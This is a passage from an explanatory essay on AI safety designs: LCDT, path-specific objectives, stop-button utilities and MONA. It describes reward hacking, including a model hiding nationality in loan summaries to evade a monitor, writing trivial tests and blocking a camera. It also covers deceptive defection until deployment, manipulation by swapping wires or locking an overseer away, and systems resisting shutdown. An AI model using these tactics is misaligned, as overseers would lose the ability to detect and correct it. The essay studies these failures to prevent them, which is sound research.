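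Shimi and Hubinger found that one permitted decision is enough to bring deception back. LCDT[1] rewrites itself in some problems. It also deliberately gives wrong answers in the repeated imitation problem, as CDT does, because each early answer directly affects the last human.

Another of their problems models a system that behaves well until nobody is watching. It goes through training steps, where an overseer sees what it does, and then deployment steps, where nobody does. It can't tell which kind of step it is in, and it forgets earlier steps. At each step it can cooperate, which earns no reward and moves it to the next step, or defect. Defecting earns a reward of 1 in training and 4 in deployment, but a system that defects in training never reaches deployment. Developers would like it to defect every time, because they would then catch it in training.

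With one step of each kind, a system that always defects earns 1. If it defects with probability 5/8, it earns 5/8 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 4, or about 1.56, so it gains by sometimes not defecting. An LCDT system assumes it can't affect the overseer, so it counts only the deployment payoff and always defects. LCDT[1] lets the system take its influence over the overseer into account again, which restores its reason to behave well while the overseer might be watching.

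### Holding one sensitive variable at its natural value

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, protect a chosen variable instead of counting decisions. They call a variable delicate if designers can't easily say what value it should have and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may not trust themselves to rank them or may think it wrong to try. In other cases, the law may forbid deliberately influencing a variable, such as a market price that a trading system could move.

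Their method has three steps. The designer draws a causal graph and marks the delicate variable, Z. The designer then picks a default action, ā, and works out what value Z would take if the system did that. Finally, the system scores each action a by the utility it would bring if Z kept this natural value while everything else responded to a:

V(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Ordinary planning uses Z(a) in place of Z(ā). LCDT makes a similar substitution but holds people's decisions fixed. A path-specific objective can keep the arrows into a person's decisions if they lie on paths that don't pass through Z.

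Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural value. The best is to simulate what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge. Designers who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable usually drifts, or assume it stays at its present value. With any of these methods, the estimate must not depend on what the system does.

In the simplest test, a system wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the system can push that person into a river. An ordinary planner pushes and collects 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and holds it at "on the path", pushing gains nothing and the system takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the system takes the short path, so it still adapts to changes in the delicate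 variable without trying to cause them.

#### A tutor that may teach but not tempt

A hypothetical tutoring system shows what this adds to LCDT. Its utility is the number of problems a pupil solves next week, which is the number attempted times the success rate. The number attempted depends on what the pupil enjoys, which the designer marks as delicate. The success rate depends on what the pupil understands, which the designer leaves open to influence. The default action is to set routine exercises. LCDT treats both the pupil's attempts and answers as decisions, and the fixed prior puts all its weight on the default action.

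| Tutor's action | Success rate | Problems attempted | Value under CDT | Value under the path-specific objective | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set routine exercises | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explain the method | 0.8 | 12 | 9.6 | 8 | 5 |
| Add streaks and alarms that make practice compulsive | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The CDT tutor makes practice compulsive. The LCDT tutor is indifferent between the three actions. The tutor with the path-specific objective explains the method, because its objective counts the higher success rate but not the extra attempts. The explanation also makes the pupil enjoy mathematics a little more, an effect the tutor neither seeks nor avoids.

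That neutrality can harm the pupil. Suppose the tutor could also use a punishing drill that raises the success rate to 0.9 but puts the pupil off the subject, so that attempts fall to 3. The pupil would solve 2.7 problems. The path-specific objective still uses 10 attempts, which gives the drill a value of 9, so the tutor chooses the drill over the explanation.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which a system has when it can gain utility by influencing a variable, from an impact incentive, which also covers influence that is a side effect. Path-specific objectives remove only the instrumental kind. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in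 the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They admit that nobody knows how to prove a variable stable.

In their simulation of a recommender system, users grew more interested in any topic they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. A recommender trained in the ordinary way gradually drew in predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent added to training time. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each user the same topics.

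Small choices in how the designer draws the graph also matter a great deal. If one node represents everything the pupil believes, it includes both an understanding of fractions and a false belief that there is a test tomorrow. Protecting that node stops the tutor from teaching, but leaving it open gives the tutor a reason to invent the test. Choosing what to protect is also an ethical decision. Many parents would want a tutor to try to make their child love mathematics, which this designer has ruled out.

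Beyond a single step, designers also can't measure an action's effect along selected paths with experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need some way to observe variables such as beliefs.

### A stop button and two imagined worlds

Shutdown is a natural candidate for narrow protection. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that systems that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

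A forum writer, tailcalled (2021), in *Stop button*, proposed holding fixed only whether people want to press. The utility function is

U = B_s + V_f

Here B means that someone or something presses the button and the system then shuts down, and V is the system's original goal. The subscript s means "if a human tried to press the button", and f means "if no human tried". The system scores each policy in both imagined worlds and adds the scores.

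Talking people out of pressing the button gains nothing, because whether they try is already fixed in each world. If the system pressed the button itself, it would ruin V_f. Disabling the button would ruin B_s, so the system has a positive reason to keep it working. In the earlier off-switch example, Holtman's system left the switch alone because disabling it carried a penalty. If it could instead gain 0.5 by dismantling the switch for materials, it would value dismantling at 10.5 and complying at 10, and would dismantle the switch. If B is worth 5, tailcalled's system values complying at 15 and dismantling at 10.5, so it leaves the switch alone.

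The system can still influence the same people through other routes. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people trust the system so much that they plan to destroy the button, and the system persuades them to keep it. An LCDT system, by contrast, has no reason even to report that a button is broken. But the goal V can also give tailcalled's system reasons to influence people in other ways, including by hiding its faults.

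tailcalled listed several flaws. The system has a reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to press. It might keep people alive in terrible conditions so that they can still express that wish. It also has no reason to make the machines it builds stop when it does, so it could shut down obediently while its drones carry on.

#### Coincidence and causation

Steven Byrnes questioned whether the proposal needed imagined worlds. In the discussion under *Background 1*, part of an essay on what a correctable system should have preferences about, he suggested ranking actual outcomes instead. The best is that he doesn't press the switch, the next best is that he presses it and the system turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the system keeps running.

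In reply, tailcalled pointed out that this ranking rewards a coincidence between the press and the shutdown. A system that adopts it does best if nobody presses, so it has a reason to talk Byrnes out of pressing. Byrnes presumably wants his attempt to press to cause the shutdown, and stating that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Byrnes then asked about a system that ranks complete histories of the world and marks down any in which it manipulates people or disables the switch. The ranking could also take account of what the system was trying to do. Tailcalled conceded that this would make the system correctable, but said that a ranking that covers the system's own reasoning refers back to the process doing the ranking. The two didn't settle whether this is a serious obstacle. Byrnes's version also requires someone who can recognise and score manipulation,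 a task Shimi and Hubinger had hoped to avoid.

#### People who do react

In tailcalled's training scheme, the system's actions don't affect whether simulated people want to press the button, whereas real people react to what a system does. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res and led the 2015 work on criteria for correctable systems, thought a capable system would notice that the simulated people don't react. The rest of its training would teach it that causes have effects, so people's wish to stop it would look like a strange exception. Once in use, it would find that the exception no longer held, and its good behaviour in training would be a poor guide to what it did next.

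Soares also showed how someone could exploit the assumption. A system that thinks its behaviour can't affect whether people want to stop it will bet heavily that they won't want to, even while it does something alarming. In tailcalled's version, a stranger offers it $100,000 if it can do something very unsafe without being shut down, and it accepts. Soares still thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it".

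For a stop button, tailcalled thought the gap between training and reality might not matter, because the system shuts down at the first sign that anyone wants it to, so it has little time to learn that people are reacting. In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up from December 2021, tailcalled conceded that this argument fails for richer kinds of control.

The example there is a system that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a food, and simulated people say at random moments that they want it. The system learns to follow what people say because that is its only evidence about which food earns the reward. At a real meetup, people object to a dish just after the system suggests it. After several objections, the system can infer that its suggestions are prompting them. The objections then no longer look like evidence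 about the secret food, so the system has no reason to act on them.

Training can hardly correct this, because it almost never produces such a run of objections. If an unprompted objection has a one in ten chance of coming just after a suggestion, six in a row will do so by luck about once in a million episodes.

### Rewarding each step for how useful it looks

The argument with Soares depends on whether a method changes how a system plans or how developers train it. LCDT[N] changes planning. Path-specific objectives and the stop button define what a system should maximise. A system with an explicit causal model could plan with either formula, but both objectives are meant to be instilled through training. A fourth method, MONA, changes only the training signal and does not specify how the finished model plans.

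MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to deal with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were mainly concerned with multi-step hacks, since an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action according to the reward it earns now plus all the rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards. In their place an overseer scores the action for how useful it looks for the rest of the task:

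reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must give this score without seeing the outcome. Honest requests can then earn reward again. An overseer can approve of asking someone to open a door and disapprove of shouting "fire", even though both work through the same person.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA system choosing an action has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. But an incentive to control the approval is an incentive to mislead whoever gives it. MONA also can't prevent flattery that is rewarded within a single reply, such as telling users what they already believe.

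#### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks and gave both methods the same rewards. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

In the first, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but ignores how much of the problem they cover, so trivial tests can score as well as thorough ones. Ordinary training also rewards the choice of tests when the code later passes them, and the model learned to write trivial tests that bad code could pass. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns no such reward. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back.

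In the second task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

Ordinary training produced scores that should have been impossible without knowing the applicant's nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

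In the third task, the system should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so a system that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates from data the original team had released for a neural-network version of this task.

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
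|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from Heath's own experiment. The original approval scores came from a perfect calculation of the intended behaviour, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced them with two simple classifiers, one trained to recognise intended behaviour and the other to recognise cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score.

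The system never cheated, but it rarely completed the task. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained the best run for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the pilot runs used a single random seed. Longer training might restore the system's competence or bring the cheating back.

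#### What the short view costs

MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the trained system performs at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately measures how well that expert would do from each resulting position. With ideal approval, the system performs as well as any system could.

Real overseers approve only plans that make sense to them. The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored it badly, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The paper concluded in January 2025 that the risks from existing systems were too small to justify giving up such plans, and recommended MONA only for much more capable systems or for cases where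 even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

They also warn that MONA removes a reward for long schemes but doesn't guarantee that none appear. A model might carry out the first half of a scheme only because that half looks useful. It might also have picked up aims of its own elsewhere in training, and MONA doesn't stop it from planning to pursue them.

### Training on how people respond

Basing approval on what actually happens next can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. They passed each rewritten application to a second model, frozen so that it couldn't learn, and scored the rewrite by how good that model's decision was. The first model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model decided accordingly.

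In this small case, a system learned to steer another decision-maker because it was rewarded for the result. The decision-maker was a language model with no reason to be on guard, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily a person would be swayed. A 2024 study by Williams and colleagues dealt more directly with people's feedback by examining manipulation and deception in language models trained on it. Farquhar and colleagues cite that study among demonstrations of reward hacking in language models.

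The same open link can also make a system more helpful, as it did for Wu and colleagues' model, whose reward depended on simulated users' replies. MONA excludes all such rewards because training can't distinguish a response that helped the user from one that steered the user towards replies that raised the score.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. In the kind that depends most on results, the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Handing the judgement to better forecasters also creates a problem. Traders in a prediction market might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high score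 and so drive up the approval without telling the overseer why.

The authors expect that overseers should usually be able to predict how useful an action will be, assuming the system continues, without watching what it does next. An overseer could reward a clarifying question this way if they can see why it is worth asking.

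## Whether the cut prevents manipulation

The milder approaches keep more of a system's usefulness than LCDT does, but each leaves the system some reason to steer people. LCDT gives up that usefulness to remove the reason altogether, which is worthwhile only if the cut does remove it. Shimi and Hubinger's evidence that it does comes from two small decision problems that they solved on paper.

### Wrong answers that make a person predictable

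In the repeated imitation problem from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the last human copies a system that has been wrong in every earlier round, while an honest system has only an even chance of the last match. Shimi and Hubinger set the reward at 1 for a match in each of the first n − 1 rounds and 2n for a match in the last, so the two strategies are worth

honest answers: (n − 1) + ½ × 2n = 2n − 1

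wrong answers until the last round: 2n

Over ten rounds, a system earns 19 on average by answering honestly and 20 by failing deliberately. A CDT system gives nine wrong answers to gain one extra point, while an LCDT system answers honestly and would do so even if the final prize were a million.

This result depends on the last human being labeled an agent. If a program without that label replaces the human, the system can take its influence on the program into account. It still can't rely on its own later answers, because LCDT holds those fixed too. If each later answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance that the other n − 2 early answers will all be wrong is 1/2ⁿ⁻². A wrong answer in the first round then gains n/2ⁿ⁻² on average and loses 1. The average gain is about 0.04 over ten rounds, so the system stays honest, but 1.5 over three rounds, so it cheats.

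Cutting the system off from its own later decisions therefore gives some protection even when a label is missing, but only against schemes that need many steps.

### Good behaviour until nobody is watching

The other test is what Shimi and Hubinger call the (N,M)-deception problem, after its N training steps and M deployment steps. The system can't tell training from deployment, and defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment.

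With one step of each kind, a system that defects with probability d expects

d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d²

which is highest at d = 5/8. Shimi and Hubinger instead report that most analyses of this version give a defection rate of 1/3. That doesn't follow from their payoffs, since a rate of 1/3 earns about 1.22 and a rate of 5/8 earns about 1.56. The figure of 1/3 is the answer to the puzzle they adapted, the absent-minded driver, in which a driver earns 0 for leaving a road at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 for passing both. They may have carried it over.

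They also call the CDT analysis difficult, because a CDT system has to decide how likely it is to be at each step. The 5/8 rate is the best one to settle on in advance. The system also has no reason to change it at the moment of choice, if it weights each step by how often it gets there. It always reaches the training step and reaches the deployment step 3/8 as often, so defecting scores 1 + 3/8 × 4 = 2.5, and cooperating also scores 5/8 × 4 = 2.5.

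The difference between 1/3 and 5/8 doesn't affect the main point, which is that a CDT system sometimes hides its fault. It hides the fault more often when deployment is long. For N training steps and M deployment steps, the best chance of cooperating at each step, c, satisfies

cᴹ = 3N / (4(N + M))

The table applies this to a single training step.

| Deployment steps | Chance of defecting at each step | Chance of passing training undetected |
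|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 25% | 75% |
| 99 | 4.8% | 95.2% |

Shimi and Hubinger said the defection rate might approach 1 when deployment steps far outnumber training steps. With their payoffs, it approaches 0 instead, which strengthens their case against CDT.

An LCDT system counts only the deployment payoff. With one deployment step, defecting is better by 4(1 − t), where t is the probability that the system is now in training. This is positive unless the system is certain that it is in training, so it always defects and the developers catch it.

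That doubt is essential, because if defecting takes effort worth 0.01, a system that is more than 99.75 per cent sure it is in training cooperates. The same system defects once it is in deployment and sure of it. It cooperated in training because it saw no benefit in defecting when the payoff would come through an overseer's decision, not because it was trying to fool anyone.

### A fault in use should also appear in training

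Hubinger explained in the comments that he wanted an LCDT system to misbehave in deployment if and only if it misbehaved in training. Developers could then adjust the system until it behaved well in training, and trust that it wasn't doing so just to pass.

The argument is convincing for faults that benefit the system directly. An LCDT system that gains by disabling an off-switch will disable it in front of the developers because it gives no weight to how they will react, whereas a CDT system with the same objective would wait.

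The claim is too strong for faults whose benefit to the system depends on a person in training but not in deployment, as with the confident system above. Developers can narrow this gap by keeping the system unsure whether it is in training or deployment, or by having sensors and programs score it in training, so that the fault benefits the system there too.

Training also has to include situations that reveal the fault. A system that has never had access to a bank account can't show what it would do with one. Removing a motive to deceive doesn't fix this ordinary limit of testing. In a discussion collected in *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies*, Treutlein agreed that deception has different solutions from other problems that arise when a system meets unfamiliar conditions, though he thought some general methods might help with both.

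Then somebody has to notice the fault, which an LCDT system has no reason to hide or reveal. If inspectors check one session in twenty at random and a visible fault occurs in every session, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing it within a hundred sessions. If the fault occurs in one session in a thousand, their chance is about half a per cent. LCDT makes inspection worth doing, because a system that hid its faults whenever an inspector was present could reduce even the first figure to zero.

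Someone can catch a fault without knowing how to correct it. Shimi considered this problem crucial, but he said that LCDT was not meant to solve it and that he didn't know how to.

### The same button with a different result

A system can also leave someone's decision alone and change what the decision does. Collman gave the example of two buttons, A and B. The system predicts which one a person will press and swaps the wiring, so that A now does what B did. The person presses the button they would have pressed anyway and gets the other button's result. LCDT cuts the arrow from the system to the person's choice but leaves the arrow from the system to the buttons.

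In an example with invented numbers, a clerk orders from one of two suppliers by pressing a left or a right button. The clerk presses left with probability 0.9, and the system gets a utility of 1 if the right-hand supplier gets the order. Making a sales pitch lowers the system's utility by 0.1 and would raise the chance of a right press to 0.6. Swapping the wires lowers its utility by 0.2. The clerk notices a swap half the time and then presses the other button to compensate. The LCDT system's prior is that it will neither make the pitch nor swap the wires.

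| Action | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Make the sales pitch | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Swap the wires | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The CDT system tries to persuade the clerk, while the LCDT system swaps the wires. The LCDT system overrates the swap because it ignores the chance that the clerk will notice and react. It gains more from swapping the more predictable the clerk is, and would gain nothing if the clerk were equally likely to press either button.

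Shimi admitted that he hadn't thought of this situation. His first reaction was to class it as open misbehaviour rather than deception, since the system wouldn't try to conceal the swap and developers could correct it in training. Collman accepted that this would work in many cases, but objected that developers can only correct the swaps they notice. After enough rounds of correction, the remaining swaps are the ones they don't notice.

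This can happen even if the system never aims for secrecy. If it has a thousand ways to change the effects of people's choices and developers spot 95 per cent of them, training can still leave it with the fifty that they missed. This objection is stronger than the original example because the usual defence of LCDT relies on correction in training.

Collman suggested that an LCDT system would have to ignore its influence on the effects of people's decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. The system would then gain nothing from swapping the wires, but it would also lose much of its remaining usefulness. For example, a robot that puts a book on a desk changes what happens when the owner decides to reach for it, and the robot would have to ignore that change.

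Force can work the same way as the swap. Threats have no value to an LCDT system, but locking an overseer in an office may be very valuable if the system's graph treats pressing a stop button as the overseer's decision and reaching the button as a separate physical event. The overseer still decides to press the button but can't reach it.

### People as machinery

The clerk in the button example at least counts as an agent. But a person could instead be modelled as a set of parts, none of which counts as an agent, and Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged this gap.

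The model could, for example, represent the person behind the door as a chain running from sound to nerve signals to muscle movements to the handle. If nothing in that chain is labeled as an agent, the system goes back to shouting "fire".

The cut can also fail to prevent manipulation when the label covers only part of a person's behaviour. Suppose the model marks a surgeon's deliberate choice as a decision but gives the startle reflex a separate, unmarked path to the surgeon's hand. The system then has no reason to argue with the surgeon, but it may have a reason to make a loud noise during an operation.

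The commenter who worried about a system changing its own logic gates expected very capable systems to treat people the same way, as "deterministic biological neural nets" whose inputs produce useful results. The commenter still thought LCDT might be worth having as an extra safeguard that gives more time for further research, but doubted it would keep working beyond some level of intelligence, because the idea of an agent is so natural to learn.

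The reply was that this last point favours LCDT, because if any capable system learns to recognise agents, it can supply the labels the rule needs. A good implementation would also keep track of having split an agent into parts, and would still treat the whole agent as beyond its influence.

A system that understands people well will probably represent them both as agents and in other ways, just as a doctor can think about a patient's wishes and a patient's liver. The rule works only if the agent label carries over to every description the system can plan with, and nobody in the discussion explained how to guarantee that.

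Shimi and Hubinger hoped that overseers could one day check this directly, by examining whether a system uses something like LCDT and whether its labelled graph is acceptable. They said the check would require a better solution to the labelling problem. It would also reject some harmless systems, since a system could be short-sighted in the right way without following LCDT.

### Learning from what similar systems did

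The same commenter suggested a way round the rule that works even when every label is correct. The system looks at records of very similar systems and finds that when they took a certain action, people responded in the desired way 90 per cent of the time. It concludes that the action is worth 0.9 times the value of that response, even though this seems odd for a system that can't influence anyone.

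The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone, leaving an open box that contains a smaller sum. The player's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Many people take only the closed box anyway, because those who do so get the million.

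A defender of LCDT replied that this would be a faulty implementation. A true LCDT system can learn from the records that people respond to systems like itself, but the cut removes that connection when the system chooses an action. The system can use the records to estimate P(h | a), how people behave when it observes the action a, but LCDT requires it to calculate the action's value with P∗(h), which is the same for every action.

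The reply is correct about LCDT as Shimi and Hubinger define it, but it offers little reassurance to anyone trying to train such a system. A learned model that predicts one event from another can easily estimate P(h | a), the probability of a human's action given the agent's own. A planner that uses this estimate regains all its incentives to manipulate people, even though its graph contains no arrow from its action to theirs. Developers therefore need to know how the system uses its graph as well as what the graph contains.

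### Rewards from a simulation

Treutlein asked about a case in which a hostile outsider runs a thousand simulations of the LCDT system and rewards each simulated copy for taking an action the outsider wants. The real system can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it may take that action in case it is. Treutlein credited James Lucassen with pointing this out to him.

LCDT offers no protection here, because the reward needn't involve anybody's decision. A short program can check what the copy does and give the reward. The program wouldn't count as an agent, so the cut leaves the path from action to reward in place.

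If the system thinks it is equally likely to be the real one or any of the thousand copies, it is about 99.9 per cent sure that it is simulated. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 in the real world and nothing in the simulation, while the action the hostile party wants earns r in the simulation and nothing in the real world. The system takes the hostile party's action whenever 1,000r is greater than 1, so a reward of just over 0.001 is enough.

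The rewarded action might be a lie to the real system's users. The system would tell the lie whether or not they would believe it, because it is rewarded just for telling it. Treutlein thought the same trick could bring strategic behaviour back into the (N,M)-deception problem, where a program could reward the system for cooperating.

He suggested either giving the system better beliefs, so that it doesn't take such simulations seriously, or using a different decision theory. He thought some ordinary training methods might already produce systems with such beliefs. The attack also has to offer something that counts in the system's utility function, and the hostile party needs a good enough copy of the system to simulate. The attack is a more remote danger than a missing label, but it rules out any general claim that an LCDT system won't deceive.

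### The price of marking too much

Several of these problems arise because the system marks too little as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger's idea of having the system copy how people talk about agents would make it mark too much. People say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, or that a car doesn't want to start, so a system that copied them would rarely miss a person.

But every extra label removes something the system can use. Suppose a greenhouse system aims to grow a heavy tomato crop, and a scale weighs the crop. The system can talk to the gardener, adjust the thermostat, open a hatch to let in bees, and water the plants.

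| What the system marks as agents | What it still has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything, including lying to the gardener |
| The gardener | Adjust the thermostat, let in bees, water the plants |
| The gardener, the thermostat and the bees | Water the plants |
| All of these and the plants | Nothing that improves the crop |

The plants lose their water because the system treats their growth as their own decision. Marking the scale as an agent would have the same effect.

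Labelling extra things as agents also makes the system ignore how its actions affect them. If the thermostat counts as an agent, the system assumes that the heating will run for the same number of hours whatever the system does. It might open a window in January to cool an overheating pump and ignore the extra fuel that the heating then burns. Over-marking errs on the side of preventing manipulation, but it adds to the harms the system ignores, which already include those it causes through people's responses.

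Copying human habits may instead lead to under-marking where it matters most. People see intentions in cars and thermostats, but they often describe thousands of human decisions as a single quantity, such as demand, turnout or traffic. A system that learned to label agents from this language might leave "demand" unmarked and try to raise it, for example by frightening people into buying. Developers could avoid this by marking every quantity that depends on human choices, but that covers most of the economy.

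### Which kinds of manipulation remain

The cut removes one motive, that of acting in order to change another agent's decision. If the system plans with the cut graph and its labels cover everyone involved, it has no reason to flatter, threaten or persuade anybody, pretend to be well behaved, or make people depend on it so that it can get something from them.

The system can still mislead people for other reasons. A companion robot might earn utility whenever a camera detects a smile. A smile is usually not a decision, and neither is the belief that causes it, so both can stay outside the cut. The robot then gains by falsely telling a lonely man that his son has phoned, because the lie makes him happy and he smiles, even though the gain doesn't depend on anything he decides to do. Marking his beliefs and feelings as part of an agent would remove the incentive to lie, but it would also remove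 the robot's incentive to cheer him up honestly.

LCDT also gives the system no reason to avoid misleading people. When a true and a false message have the same value, the system sends whichever takes less effort, and that may be the false one because it is shorter. The resulting false belief does as much damage as one the system intended to create.

LCDT protects people best when the system deals with them only as bystanders and its objective does not depend on their reactions or on the physical effects of their choices. It protects them least when the system can control the hardware that carries out their choices, or when its objective rewards what they feel or believe.

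Holtman thought LCDT could usefully suppress deception as one part of a larger design, but not in every situation, partly because a system may still gain by acting against what people expect, as in the goalkeeper example. He thought that limiting how far ahead a system plans, or making it give much less weight to later rewards, would be simpler and equally useful, but just as imperfect.

Shimi and Hubinger had considered limiting how far ahead the system plans, but rejected the idea because they didn't know how to choose the limit. Too short a limit would make the system incompetent, and too long a limit would leave room for deception. LCDT instead requires deciding what counts as an agent. Labelling humans as agents is the better protection against a lie that would benefit the system within a minute, since few systems would be useful if they planned less than a minute ahead. But a time limit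 works even if the graph is mislabelled, so it is better against a swapped wire that would benefit the system only next year.
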